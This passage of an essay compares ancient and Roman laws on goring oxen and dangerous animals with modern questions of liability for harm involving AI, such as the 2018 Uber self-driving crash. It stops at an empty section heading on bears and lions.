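# What the legal history of harmful animals suggests about accountability for AI

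## Four ways the law can answer harm done by something that is not a person

Every legal system needs rules for who pays, who is punished and what happens to the animal when an animal injures or kills someone. Such rules are among the oldest written laws. The Laws of Hammurabi, issued by a king of Babylon in the eighteenth century BCE, contain three clauses on oxen that gore people, and courts in Israel, Rome, medieval Europe and England later developed their own rules. In recent years, some lawyers have returned to these rules for help with harm involving artificial intelligence (AI). AI systems now drive cars and give advice, people have died in events that involve them, and it is often hard to say which person, if any, should be held responsible.

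### An ox and a car

Under one of Hammurabi's clauses, if an ox gores a free man to death in the street, the owner owes nothing. *How Exodus Revises the Laws of Hammurabi* (Wright, 2019) translates the ruling as "That case has no claim". Under the next clause, the owner pays half a mina of silver (thirty shekels) if the ox had a record of goring, the district had warned him, and he neither filed down its horns nor kept it under control.

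On the evening of March 18, 2018, a computer-driven Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes what happened. The driving system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her from then on, but it never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system not to brake in an emergency just to reduce the force of a collision, and relied on a human operator in the driver's seat to step in. The operator was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

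These two deaths are comparable because no one told the ox to charge and no one told the car to keep going at that moment. An owner may know an ox fairly well and still be unable to predict what it will do when a stranger walks past. Similarly, Uber's engineers knew their program but could not list in advance everything it would misread. In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, the law professor Calo (2015) treats it as a defining trait of robots that nobody can fully anticipate how they will carry out a task, which blurs the line between a person and an instrument. Neither the ox nor the driving system is much use as a defendant, because it owns nothing to pay with and cannot understand or answer a charge, although courts in medieval Europe did put pigs on trial.

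The comparison is already imperfect, because someone at Uber decided that the car would not brake in an emergency, while nobody designed the ox. An ox also usually has one obvious *keeper*, the person who owns or controls the animal and answers for it. For an AI system, the keeper might be the developer, the business that deploys it or the person using it. In Tempe, most of these roles fell to Uber, which had built the driving system, fitted it to the car and supervised the operator. In other cases, the roles are divided. When a Tesla Model Y running the company's Full Self-Driving software killed Johna Story, aged 71, on an Arizona highway in 2023, her daughter sued both Tesla and the driver. The case settled on undisclosed terms, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*, so no court ruled on which of them was the keeper.

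### The four answers

The bluntest rule is *strict liability*, which makes the keeper pay for harm even if they took every reasonable care. *Digital Analogues (Intro)* (Scherer, 2016), a short essay on how courts might classify AI, gives the example of a farmer who keeps a wolf. If the wolf gets out and kills a neighbour's chickens, the farmer must pay for them, even if the wolf had always been tame. The traditional common law (the judge-made law of England and the countries that adopted it) classes wolves as a dangerous kind of animal, so whoever keeps one takes on the risk of the harm it might do.

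Suppose instead that Fang is a Chihuahua. The neighbour might now get nothing unless he can show that this particular dog had been violent before and that its owner knew. Under *knowledge-based liability*, or *scienter* (Latin for "knowingly"), the keeper must pay only if he knew, or had been told, that this animal or thing was dangerous. Hammurabi's two clauses make a similar distinction. The owner owed nothing if the ox was not known to gore, and owed silver if it was, but only if he had also failed to do something about it.

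A legal system can also take the thing that did the harm instead of making its keeper pay. The owner hands it to the victim's family, the state confiscates it, or someone destroys it. In Exodus 21:28, the biblical counterpart to Hammurabi's first clause, the people stone an ox that has killed, nobody may eat its flesh, and the owner faces no further penalty. This protects keepers by limiting their loss to the value of the thing. The victim's family benefits only if they receive it, and a dead ox that they may not eat is of little use to them.

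The last possibility is to punish the agent, which means sanctioning the animal or machine that did the harm as a wrongdoer. This may look the same as destroying a dangerous thing, because a dog dies whether a vet puts it down to stop it biting again or a court sentences it to death for biting. The difference is the reason, which shows in what officials try to establish. They need to know whether the animal is still dangerous if they are removing a hazard, and whether it did wrong if they are punishing it. Scholars have read the stoning of the ox in Exodus both ways.

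A legal system can use several of these at once. In Exodus, as in Babylonian law, an owner faces a harsher penalty if his ox was known to gore. Under the Exodus rule, when such an ox kills someone, the ox is killed, and the owner can be put to death too unless he pays whatever ransom is imposed on him.

### Negligence and defective products

These four rules do not include *negligence*, the rule most familiar to modern lawyers, under which people have to pay only if they failed to take reasonable care. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, an essay on the history of American liability law, explains that a court applies this test by asking what a "reasonable person" would have done in the defendant's place. Negligence covers everyone's conduct, whether or not an animal is involved, so it applies alongside the special rules for animals. It is easy to confuse with knowledge-based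 liability, but the two can give opposite results. Under the old common-law rule, an owner who knew that his dog bit people still had to pay if it broke its chain and hurt someone, even if he had chained it up with great care, whereas under negligence he would not have had to pay.

Under the traditional rule that Scherer describes, an owner's liability for damage done by a dog depends first on what the owner knew about the dog. Hyperdimensional mistakenly leaves this out of its example of strict liability, in which a neighbour has to pay when their dog sneaks through a good fence and damages a car.

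Negligence is also hard to apply when machines behave in ways their makers did not expect. Reasonable care usually means guarding against what a careful person could foresee, and Calo lists foreseeability among the legal concepts that robots will strain. If the developer could not have foreseen the failure, a court may find that nobody was careless.

*Product liability* partly avoids this problem. It requires a manufacturer to pay for harm caused by a defect in its product. American judges and scholars developed the modern version in the mid-twentieth century. By then, factories sold goods to strangers on terms buyers could not negotiate, and an injured customer had little chance of proving who had been careless on the production line. The reformers therefore made manufacturers strictly liable, expecting them to invest in safety and insure against the remaining risk.

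Much depends on the kind of defect. A manufacturing defect is a fault in one item, such as a cracked bottle, while a design defect affects the whole product line. In 1998 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law strongly influence judges, recommended a different test for design defects, one that weighs a design's risks against its usefulness. Hyperdimensional points out that this test is closer to negligence than to strict liability. This matters for AI because copies of a program are identical, so a complaint about one copy will nearly always be a complaint about the design, and the victim must again argue about what the maker should reasonably have done.

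Hyperdimensional regards the whole mid-century reform as a failure and warns against repeating it with AI. The essay blames broad liability for driving vaccine makers out of the American market and for malpractice premiums that rose 30% a year between the late 1970s and early 1980s. These harms are serious, but the essay also concedes that nobody can say how many lives strict liability saved. Without some idea of that number, it is judging the reform by its harms alone.

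Oxen have no manufacturers, so for most of the history of animal law such a rule would have applied to nobody. This is probably the largest difference between the animal cases and the AI cases.

### Paying and punishing

If one man punches another, the victim can sue for his medical bills, and the state can prosecute. The lawsuit is for *compensation*, which moves a loss from the person who suffered it to someone else. The amount depends on the size of the loss. The prosecution is for *punishment*, which imposes a hardship on someone for doing wrong. Its severity depends on how bad the wrong was. A defendant can usually insure against paying compensation, but not against going to prison.

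Compensation does not require blame. Under strict liability, the farmer with the wolf pays even though he did nothing careless. Punishment for a serious crime, by contrast, normally requires a *guilty mind* (*mens rea*), a mental state such as intent or recklessness. An ox probably lacks one in the required sense. Whether any AI system could have one is debatable, but a court can award money to a family without settling that question.

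Compensation needs somebody who can pay, so it matters in practice whether an AI system could be a *legal person*, an entity, human or not, that can hold rights and duties and be sued or charged. Corporations are the standard example. They can own property, make contracts and lose lawsuits, and Scherer notes that their shareholders do not normally owe their debts unless the shareholders have misbehaved, for instance by knowingly leaving the company without enough money to meet them. Scherer imagines giving AI systems a limited version of the same status. The danger is that an AI system with no money would protect the people behind it from having to pay, and a victim who sued the system and won would collect nothing.

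Older law often combined payment and punishment. The ransom in Exodus is a sum of money, but the owner pays it to save his own life, so it resembles a commuted death sentence as much as it does damages. For AI, the two are worth keeping separate, because a rule that achieves one well may not achieve the other at all.

### The responsibility gap

Much of the current interest in analogies goes back to *The responsibility gap*, a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias. It starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely between alternatives. This works well enough for ordinary machines. If a candle burns normally and sets fire to the house, the person who lit it is responsible, but if it explodes, the maker is. The principle breaks down when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory.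 Matthias imagines a robot pet that learns by experiment that galloping saves its battery, then gallops through the flat and injures a small child. The maker did not program the gallop, and the parents did not ask for it. Nobody had enough control over the robot's behaviour to be justly held responsible, even though the harm came from something that decided what to do. Matthias calls such cases the *responsibility gap*, and argues that society cannot realistically avoid it by giving up learning machines.

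Matthias's argument is stronger about blame than about compensation. He deliberately treats moral and legal responsibility together, including liability, and holds that a maker without control cannot justly be held liable either. But the farmer with the wolf had no control over it once it escaped, and the common law still made him pay because he had chosen to keep it. A legislature could apply the same rule to robot pets. Matthias partly allows for this in a footnote on learning elevators, where he accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such a product without properly warning of its dangers. Strict liability cannot provide someone who deserves punishment, a narrower problem that the philosopher John Danaher calls the retribution gap.

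It is also easy to see a gap where there is none. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the Tempe crash lay with the operator, who was distracted by her phone throughout the trip, although the car had also misread what was in front of it. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators, weak oversight by the state of Arizona, and the pedestrian's decision to cross away from a crosswalk. The board does not decide who is legally liable, but a court would have had plenty of human fault to consider.

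### What an analogy can settle

Common-law judges facing a new kind of harm generally look for something older that it resembles and borrow its rules. Scherer thought Congress was unlikely to pass a law on AI liability soon, and expected American judges to take this approach with AI. Crootof's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy* (2018), a study of weapons that select their own targets, describes the main legal benefit of analogy as extending existing law to new technology, which leaves fewer areas with no law. Old cases also record how people behaved under each rule. If owners in several unrelated societies resisted paying for dangers they had no warning of, AI companies probably would too.

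An analogy cannot show which rule is best. Scherer offers five models for an AI system (a corporation, an animal, an employee, a child and a prisoner), and they lead to quite different results. He says the choice between them depends on how sceptical one is of the technology and whether one accepts treating an artificial system as a person. Those judgments come before the analogy and largely determine the result. Even someone who chooses the animal model must still decide whether the system is more like a wolf or a Chihuahua, and that choice alone can determine whether the victim receives any compensation.

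A comparison can also mislead by implying features the new thing lacks. Calo recalls that courts struggled to find the right metaphor for the internet and expects them to struggle again with robots. Crootof concludes that every available comparison for autonomous weapons, including animals, misrepresents some legally important trait, and that new law has to fill the gap. Comparisons between civilian AI and animals face related objections.

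Rebecca Crootof raised a further difficulty for autonomous weapons in an article for Just Security. Their closest match may be the dogs that armies trained in the Second World War to carry explosives under enemy tanks, since the dogs acted independently, could learn, and could not be guilty of a war crime. But there is hardly any law on animal combatants, so lawyers can borrow almost nothing from the analogy. Laws on animals that kill passers-by in peacetime go back about four thousand years, but they conflict with one another.

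## The goring ox in Mesopotamian, biblical and rabbinic law

In 1945 and 1947, archaeologists digging on the outskirts of Baghdad found two clay tablets of laws from Eshnunna, a kingdom east of the Tigris that Hammurabi later conquered. The laws are older than Hammurabi's, but nobody knows by how much. *The Laws of Eshnunna* (Yaron, 1988) translates them and describes them as a loose compilation of precedents and ordinances, not an attempt at a complete code. Sections 53 to 57 deal with oxen and dogs that kill.

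### A warning and a failure to act

Section 54 applies when an ox has a record of goring and the authorities of the ward (the local district) have told its owner so. If he fails to guard it and it gores a man to death, he must pay two-thirds of a mina of silver (forty shekels). If the victim is a slave, he pays fifteen shekels. The next two clauses set the same sums for a vicious dog. Some scholars translate the word for "vicious" as "rabid", but Yaron points out that anyone with a rabid dog would kill it at once rather than try to guard it.

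The owner therefore paid only if he had received a warning and then failed to restrain the animal. Hammurabi's section 251 has the same two conditions. According to Yaron, the warning had to be official, so neighbours' gossip or the owner's own suspicions were apparently not enough. This made liability fairly easy to prove, since a court could ask the ward whether it had given notice instead of guessing what the owner knew. But it also meant that an owner had no legal reason to find out about his animal's temper before the ward did.

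| What happens | Eshnunna | Hammurabi | Exodus |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ox with no record kills a free person | No clause | Owner owes nothing | People stone the ox; owner owes nothing more |
| A warned owner's ox kills a free person | 40 shekels | 30 shekels | People stone the ox; owner dies or pays a ransom |
| A warned owner's ox kills a slave | 15 shekels | 20 shekels | People stone the ox; owner pays 30 shekels |
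| An ox kills another ox | Owners share the price of the live ox and the carcass | No clause | The same, but full replacement for a known gorer |

Yaron thinks Eshnunna probably followed Hammurabi's rule for an ox with no record. If an owner had been warned about his ox and it killed a free man, he paid forty shekels, a modest sum by Eshnunna's standards. A man who bit off someone's nose or destroyed an eye paid more, a mina (sixty shekels). A man who killed someone in a brawl paid the same forty shekels as the ox's owner. Whoever set these amounts seems to have regarded ignoring a warning about an ox as roughly as bad as an unplanned killing.

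Neither collection settles whether an owner could avoid payment by showing that he had tied the ox up properly before it broke loose. Richard Haase, another historian of these laws, thought he could, which would make the rule a form of negligence. Yaron considers it more likely that a warned owner had to pay however careful he had been, which would be strict liability from the day of the warning. Hammurabi's wording seems to favour Haase, since the law would have little reason to mention particular precautions if an owner who took them still had to pay.

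Section 58 of the Eshnunna laws has the same two conditions but a far harsher result. A wall is about to fall, the ward warns its owner, he does not strengthen it, and it collapses and kills a free man. The lawmakers classed this as a matter of life, under a royal decree. The owner could therefore die for an omission that would have cost the owner of an ox forty shekels. Martin David, and later Dieter Nörr, attributed the difference to the ox having a will of its own, unlike a wall. If they were right, this is a very early case of lawmakers treating a keeper more leniently because the thing that killed had acted by itself.

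Yaron doubts this explanation. The owner's fault was the same in both cases, and one could object that neither Mesopotamian collection otherwise considers what an animal wants. He suspects that a king issued the rule on walls after one outrageous collapse, while the ox clauses came from ordinary court practice.

### Exodus

The rules in *Exodus 21:28–36* (Biblia's English version) also depend on whether the owner was warned. But whereas a Mesopotamian owner owed a fixed sum, an Israelite owner must pay whatever ransom is demanded to save his life. The rules set a fixed payment only when the victim is a slave, whose master receives thirty shekels.

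In Exodus, the same rule applies if the ox kills someone's son or daughter. St. Mary's University's *The Goring Ox*, a table of parallel laws, compares this with one of Hammurabi's clauses on builders, under which the builder's son must die if a badly built house collapses and kills the client's son. The Exodus rule may be there to keep the penalty on the owner himself rather than his child.

The other large difference is that Exodus requires the ox to be stoned, even when the victim is a slave. Jackson (1974), in *The Goring Ox Again*, stresses that neither the laws of Eshnunna nor those of Hammurabi require anyone to kill the animal. A Babylonian owner might well have chosen to slaughter a dangerous ox to avoid paying again.

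Where an ox kills another ox, by contrast, Exodus 21:35 is almost identical to section 53 of the Eshnunna laws. The owners sell the live ox and divide both the money and the carcass. Yaron thinks both rules came from a practice common across the ancient Near East. One advantage of this practice is that nobody needs to know which ox started the fight. If the surviving ox was already known to gore and its owner had not guarded it, Exodus 21:36 makes him replace the dead ox in full. There is little evidence of how such disputes went in practice. Yaron mentions one lawsuit from Nuzi, a town in northern Mesopotamia, which depended on proof that the surviving ox had gored the dead one.

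### The harmless ox and the forewarned ox

The Mishnah, the collection of Jewish law that rabbis compiled around 200 CE, developed these verses into a graded system of liability. An ox with no record of goring is *tam*, or harmless, while one whose owner has had formal warnings is *mu'ad*, or forewarned. According to Sefaria's *Mishnat Bava Kama*, the owner of a tam ox pays half the loss it causes, and the victim can collect only from the value of the ox. The owner of a mu'ad ox pays the whole loss from his own property.

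The rabbis disagreed about how an ox changes status. In the Hebrew text in Perseids' *Mishnah Tractate Bava Qamma*, Rabbi Judah requires witnesses to have testified against the ox on three days, while Rabbi Meir requires only three occasions. On either view, full payment begins with the fourth goring. The ox can become tam (presumed harmless) again after three days without goring, according to Rabbi Judah, or when children can stroke it without being gored, according to Rabbi Meir.

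Suppose an ox worth 60 dinars (silver coins) gores a neighbour's ox worth 200, and the carcass is worth 40. The neighbour has lost 160. If the attacking ox is tam, its owner owes half the loss, which is 80, but the payment is capped at the ox's value, so the neighbour collects only 60 and bears the other 100. If witnesses have testified against the ox on three earlier days, it is mu'ad, and its owner must pay the full 160, more than twice what the animal is worth. If the attacking ox were worth 300, the cap would make no difference, and the neighbour would receive 80 for a tam ox and 160 for a mu'ad one.

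This system also fixed a flaw in the older rule. Dividing the combined value of the live ox and the carcass equally works well when the two oxen were worth about the same, which Yaron thinks was the original assumption. If both were worth 200 dinars and the carcass is worth 40, each owner ends up with 120 and so loses 80. But if an ox worth 200 dinars kills one worth 20, leaving a carcass worth 4, equal division gives the owner of the dead ox 102, a profit of 82. Under the Mishnah's rule he gets 8 dinars, half of his 16-dinar loss.

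Nobody has warned the owner of a tam ox, so it is not obvious why he should pay anything. The Talmud, the later rabbinic discussion of the Mishnah, takes up this question in a passage that Hadran's *Bava Kamma 15* summarises. One rabbi, Rav Papa, held that half damages were an ordinary debt, but the discussion concludes that they are a fine, meant to make owners watch their animals. Only courts in the land of Israel could impose fines, so a victim in Babylonia could not get a judgment there against the owner of a tam ox. If he managed to seize payment himself, however, the court let him keep it.

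The half rate applied only to behaviour that was unusual for the animal. For cattle, the Mishnah lists goring, pushing, biting, lying down on things and kicking. Every owner should expect his animal to eat produce and to break things as it walks, so it counts as forewarned for such damage from the start. A wolf, lion, bear, leopard, panther or snake also counts as forewarned from the start, although Rabbi Eliezer made an exception for tame ones other than snakes. English judges later made a similar distinction between wild species and ordinary animals with a dangerous habit their keeper knew about.

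The role of precautions is uncertain in the Mesopotamian laws, and the rabbis openly disagreed about it. In *Mishnayos Bava Kamma Perek 4 Mishnah 9* (*perek* means chapter), an owner ties his ox up with reins or locks the gate properly, but the ox gets out and does damage. Rabbi Meir made the owner pay whether or not the ox was forewarned. Rabbi Judah excused an owner who had properly secured a forewarned ox, and his view eventually prevailed. Yaron also quotes Rabbi Eliezer's opinion that the only way to guard such an ox is the slaughterer's knife.

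Under the same passage, anyone who borrows, rents or minds an ox, paid or unpaid, takes over the owner's liability. If the owner cannot understand a warning, because he is a child or someone else the law treats as incompetent, the court appoints a steward and warns the steward instead, according to *Mishnayos Bava Kamma Perek 4 Mishnah 4*. Without this rule, such an owner's ox could gore indefinitely without ever becoming mu'ad.

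### An ox before twenty-three judges

If an ox of either status kills a person, it must die. Under *Mishnayos Bava Kamma Perek 4 Mishnah 5*, the owner of a mu'ad ox also pays a ransom, but the owner of a tam ox is exempt. Maimonides' twelfth-century code, in Sefaria's *Mishneh Torah, Damages to Property 7.11*, applies half damages when a tam ox injures a person without killing him. An injured man can therefore recover something from the owner of a tam ox, as can a man whose own ox it killed, but a dead man's family cannot. If a mu'ad ox kills a slave, its owner pays thirty silver coins, whether the slave was worth a fortune or a single dinar.

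The rabbis softened the biblical threat to the owner by reading "its owner also shall be put to death" as death at the hands of God, so no human court executed him. The Talmud, in Sefaria's *Bava Kamma 43b*, treats the ransom as atonement rather than a fine, so an owner can owe it on his own admission. But judges could condemn the ox only if witnesses had testified.

A court of twenty-three judges tried an ox on a capital charge, as it did a person (Sanhedrin 1:4). Talmudology's *Zevachim 70b ~ The Prosecution (& Punishment) of Animals* explains that the rabbis based this rule on a verse that mentions the deaths of the ox and its owner together. They inferred that a court should condemn the ox in the way it would condemn the owner.

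The rabbis extended this parallel to intent. A person deserved execution only for an intentional killing, so the same applied to an ox, as the commentary in *Mishnayos Bava Kamma Perek 4 Mishnah 6* explains. If an ox rubbed against a wall for pleasure and the wall fell on someone, the court spared the ox. OU Torah's *Baba Kama 4:6-7* lists other exempt cases, including an ox that aimed at another animal and hit a person. The owner might still owe a ransom, for instance if the ox had knocked down walls this way before. Rabbi Judah disagreed, but most of the rabbis would stone even an ownerless ox, whose trial could not have been a way of punishing a keeper.

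Practical concerns still affected whether and when judges heard a claim for damages. Talmudology quotes a rule for an ox that has both killed a person and caused other damage. If the ox is tam, the judges try it for its life and never hear the damages claim. If it is mu'ad, they hear the damages claim first. This is probably because damages for a tam ox come only out of the animal, and nobody may benefit from a condemned ox, whereas the owner of a mu'ad ox can pay from his other property.

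### Why stone an ox?

Although all this looks like punishment, the Exodus rule is many centuries older than the Mishnah, and scholars disagree about the original purpose of the stoning. J. J. Finkelstein's *The Ox That Gored*, published posthumously in 1981, argued that an ox that killed a person had offended against the order of creation, since Genesis puts human beings in charge of the animals. Talmudology quotes his description of the act as an "insurrection against the hierarchic order established by Creation". Finkelstein did not think the ox was guilty in the way a murderer is. In his view, killing a human being was enough to make it an object of public horror, whether it had killed out of viciousness or by an involuntary movement.

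Several features of the biblical text support Finkelstein's view. Elsewhere in the Bible, stoning is a punishment for grave religious crimes such as worshipping other gods, and Finkelstein classed the ox's act with these as a kind of high treason. An ox that kills another ox is sold rather than stoned, although it may be just as bad-tempered. Exodus separates the rules for the two cases with clauses about uncovered pits, whereas the Eshnunna laws place them side by side. Scholars who give the stoning a religious explanation also cite Genesis 9:5, in which God will demand human lifeblood from every living thing.

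Jackson argues that the stoning began as self-protection and that people came to see it as punishment only later. He says stoning would have been the wrong penalty if the Israelites had regarded the ox as a murderer, because the Bible's laws on homicide never prescribe it. A dead man's kinsman pursued the killer and executed him on the spot, normally with a sword, whereas stoning required a crowd. Exodus also contains no sign of a trial for the ox.

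In biblical stories, crowds that feel threatened turn to stoning without involving a court. Moses fears that the Israelites will stone him when they have no water, and David's men threaten to stone David after raiders carry off their families. Jackson's closest parallel to the stoning of the ox is in Exodus 19, where God puts Mount Sinai out of bounds. Any person or animal that touches the mountain must be stoned or shot, and nobody may lay a hand on the offender. Intention is irrelevant there, and people use stones so that they can kill from a distance. They might well have preferred to kill an ox that had killed someone from a distance too.

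Jackson also suggests that the first people to stone oxen, who were semi-nomadic, may have been content to drive the animal into the desert. He cites a report of some Arab groups doing this. This practice would help explain why the more dispersed, settled population of Babylonia had no such rule. He accepts that the ox dies in the Exodus law as written, so his suggestion is a guess about an earlier practice, and there is little evidence to test it against.

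The ban on eating the meat is harder for Jackson to explain. A community that only wanted to be rid of a dangerous animal could have slaughtered it and eaten it. Jackson replies that the ban follows from the way the ox died. The next chapter of Exodus forbids eating animals torn in the field, and a stoned carcass would have been in much the same state, especially after scavengers found it. That is plausible, but it depends on people being too frightened of the ox to slaughter it normally, and owners must have handled difficult oxen all the time.

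The two accounts are partly about different periods. Finkelstein was mainly explaining what the rule meant to the biblical writers, while Jackson was explaining where the practice came from. Jackson accepts that both religious and penal interpretations eventually appeared. In a passage that Talmudology quotes, he suggests that stoning oxen was "the parent, rather than the child" of the idea that God punishes animals. Exodus gives little help in deciding whether the stoning was meant to remove a hazard or punish a wrongdoer, because it doesn't require anyone to ask whether the ox is likely to kill again or whether it meant to kill. By the time of the Mishnah, judges had to ask what the ox had intended. This fits Jackson's order of events, although the Mishnah is too late to show how the practice began.

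## Greek and Roman law: banishing, surrendering or paying for the animal

Like the rabbis, Athenian officials tried animals for homicide, and they also tried objects. Aristotle's *Athenian Constitution*, an account of the city's government from the fourth century BCE, lists separate courts for deliberate killings, unintentional killings, and killings that the defendant admitted but claimed were lawful. Cases against animals or lifeless things went to the King (by then the title of a magistrate who looked after religious business) and the heads of the old Athenian tribes.

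### Athens

These officials sat at the Prytaneion, the town hall. If a stone or a piece of iron struck and killed a man, and his relatives had the object but could not find out who threw it, they could prosecute the object. In his *Description of Greece*, the travel writer Pausanias traces the practice to the first killing of an ox at the altar of Zeus. The killer left his axe behind and fled into exile, so the Athenians tried the axe and acquitted it. They still repeated the trial every year in Pausanias's time, the second century CE.

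Plato's *Laws*, which drafts a legal code for an imaginary city, contains a fuller procedure. If a mule or any other animal kills someone, the victim's relatives prosecute it for murder and choose officials to judge the case. If the judges convict the animal, the relatives kill it and throw its body outside the country's borders. Plato exempts animals that kill during a public contest, presumably because the competitors had accepted the danger. Lifeless things that kill, other than lightning, are also thrown over the border after the nearest neighbour tries them. No one pays the victim's family in either case, though an owner may lose a valuable mule.

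Plato describes the trial of an object as a way for the relative to atone for himself and his kin. Greeks thought of a killing as a kind of stain, and Aristotle mentions that the King ordered people charged with homicide to keep away from temples and the marketplace. *The Last Best Chance*, a legal-history study, interprets the Prytaneion procedure as a last resort for Athenians, who felt that the law had to deal with every killing, even when no human killer was known. Lionetti (2026), in *Processo agli oggetti, agli animali e contro ignoti, in Grecia*, says that scholars have neglected this court, and explains its jurisdiction through *thymos*, the Greek word for spirit or anger, which on this view allowed people to attribute acts to things that were not human. This explanation fits animals such as mules better than objects such as roof tiles. The last-resort interpretation fits both, and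 also explains why the same court heard cases against unknown people.

Athenians had a different rule for a dog that bit someone, which they attributed to the lawgiver Solon. The owner had to put a collar and a cord three cubits long (about four and a half feet) on the dog and hand it over to the victim, and the rule included no compensation (Klausberger, 2025). In *Actio de pauperie*, a study of Roman liability for domestic animals, Klausberger thinks the purpose was to let the victim take revenge on the dog.

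### The Roman choice

Roman lawyers traced their own rule to the Twelve Tables, Rome's first written laws, from the mid-fifth century BCE. If a four-footed animal did damage, its owner had to hand it over to the victim or pay for the harm. Most of what historians know about this rule comes from the jurist Ulpian, who wrote more than six centuries later, and from extracts that the emperor Justinian's lawyers compiled in the sixth century CE in the Digest, a collection of legal writing. Jackson's *Liability for Animals in Roman Law* (1978) warns that every Roman remedy presents major difficulties for historians. The rules that follow are therefore those of the developed law, and nobody can be sure how much of it the Twelve Tables contained.

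Modern lawyers call the Roman claim for damage by an animal the *actio de pauperie*. *Pauperies* meant damage that an animal does without committing a legal wrong. Ulpian wrote that an animal cannot commit one "because it is deficient in reason" (*The Digest or Pandects*, trans. Scott, 1932). The owner was still strictly liable and had to pay or surrender the animal, even if nobody had warned him about it. Klausberger finds it astonishing that the much older laws of Eshnunna and Hammurabi depended more on the owner's fault than the Roman rule did.

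The owner of the damaged property could bring the claim, and so could others who stood to lose by the damage, such as a clothes cleaner (a fuller) who would have to answer to his customers for a torn cloak. A free person injured by an animal could recover his medical costs and the value of the work he missed, but nothing for disfigurement, because, as the jurist Gaius explained, nobody can put a price on a free person's body. By the same reasoning, a free person's life had no price, and the Digest's chapter on this action sets no sum for a death, whereas Hammurabi's laws set thirty shekels.

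### Contrary to nature

The victim could claim only if the animal had acted contrary to its nature. If a horse kicked a man who was stroking it, its owner was liable. If it kicked because somebody had hit it, the victim had to sue that person. An owner was not liable under this action if his mule tipped its load onto someone because the ground was uneven or the driver had overloaded it. He was also not liable if his dog broke away from the person walking it and someone else could have held it more firmly. In these cases, the victim had to sue whoever had been careless, under the *lex Aquilia*, a general statute on wrongful damage.

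The phrase "contrary to nature" is puzzling, because Ulpian's examples include a horse that habitually kicks and an ox that habitually butts. Medieval commentators took the phrase to mean contrary to the habits of the species. Since the nineteenth century, some scholars have seen it as an attempt to find something like fault in the animal. Klausberger rejects this because Ulpian had just said that an animal cannot do wrong, and thinks the jurists were asking where the danger came from. On this reading, the owner bore the risk that a tame animal would suddenly revert to its original wildness. If a blow, a bad driver or another animal set it off, the danger came from outside the animal.

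The reported cases mostly support Klausberger's view. When two rams or bulls fought and one died, Quintus Mucius, a jurist of the Roman Republic, allowed a claim only if the dead animal had not started the fight. This rule could reflect blame, but it also fits a search for the source of the danger. Unlike the Near Eastern practice of splitting the loss, it required a judge to find out which animal had attacked first. In another case, a groom was leading a horse into the stable of an inn when the horse sniffed at a mule, which kicked out and broke the groom's leg. The jurist Alfenus said the groom could sue the mule's owner, so he evidently did not count the sniffing as provocation.

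Victims could also lose their claims through their own behaviour. Paulus, another jurist, considered a man who runs into a shop to escape a magistrate and is bitten by a fierce dog. Some authorities would have refused him a claim unless the dog was loose. Klausberger suggests that they thought the man had been careless, and points out that a Roman judge had to award full damages or none, so he could not reduce them for carelessness.

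### How surrender limited the owner's loss

Suppose a mule worth 500 sesterces kicks and kills a neighbour's horse worth 2,000, and the carcass is worth nothing. The mule's owner can pay 2,000 and keep the mule, or hand it over and owe nothing more. A sensible owner would hand it over. He would lose 500, and the neighbour would get a mule worth 500 and bear the remaining loss of 1,500. If the horse had survived with injuries that cost 300 to treat, the owner would have paid the 300 and kept the mule. A sensible owner therefore loses either the amount of the damage or the value of the animal, whichever is smaller.

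Gaius defended this limit in discussing slaves and sons, saying it would be unjust if their wickedness cost a master or father more than their bodies were worth. Klausberger argues that the purpose of surrender had changed by then. In early Roman law, it was probably a way for the victim to get hold of the animal and take revenge, as under Solon's rule. Once Romans cared more about compensation, surrender became a privilege for the owner.

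Klausberger identifies two flaws in this limit. It did not help the owner of a valuable animal that did slight damage, and it left most of the victim's loss uncompensated when a nearly worthless animal did great harm. The limit also did not depend on what the owner knew. The rabbis too limited payment to the value of the ox, but only until witnesses had testified against it often enough. A Roman whose horse had kicked people for years could still surrender it and owe nothing more, unless the victim could prove carelessness. He might even lose less than if he had surrendered a quiet horse. In another part of the Digest that Scott translates, Paulus reports that most authorities classed butting oxen and kicking mules as vicious, and such animals presumably sold for less.

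### A debt attached to the animal

In Roman law, the victim sued whoever owned the animal at the time of the lawsuit, even if someone else had owned it when it did the damage. If a man sold his horse after it kicked a passer-by, the passer-by had to sue the buyer. Lawyers summed this up as *noxa caput sequitur*, or liability follows the individual that did the harm.

This seems hard on the buyer, who had nothing to do with the accident. Klausberger defends it as convenient for victims, who did not have to find out who had owned the animal at the time. The jurists treated a slave sold with such a liability as defective goods, so the buyer could recover his loss from the seller. Klausberger thinks the same reasoning applied to animals. Buyers could also protect themselves by contract. Jackson cites a standard promise for the sale of oxen, recorded in Varro's farming manual of the first century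 BCE, in which the seller guaranteed that the oxen were healthy and free of *noxa*. Translators disagree about whether *noxa* here meant existing liabilities or dangerous habits.

If the animal died before the parties had formally settled what the trial was about, the victim's claim ended. Ulpian insisted that an owner could surrender only a live animal. On Klausberger's reading, if the animal died after that point, the trial went on and the owner had to pay the full damage because he had nothing to surrender. If a third person killed it during the trial, the owner could instead transfer to the victim his own claim against the killer. An owner who lied in court about whether the animal was his also lost the right to surrender it. Attaching liability to a thing gives its owner some reason to get rid of it, but Ulpian does not discuss an owner who slaughtered the animal as soon as he heard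 that a victim was planning to sue.

Under Roman law, a wild animal that escaped, such as a bear, belonged to nobody, and anyone who killed it could keep the carcass. Because liability followed ownership, the animal's victims had nobody to sue. Scholars disagree about whether the action covered captive wild animals that did harm without escaping. Klausberger thinks it never did, since a bear that mauls someone is acting according to its nature. Jackson finds the arguments for excluding wild animals unconvincing. Andreas Wacke called Ulpian's reasoning absurd because it would let a lion's owner avoid liability by pointing out that lions are aggressive.

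### Bears and lions beside the road

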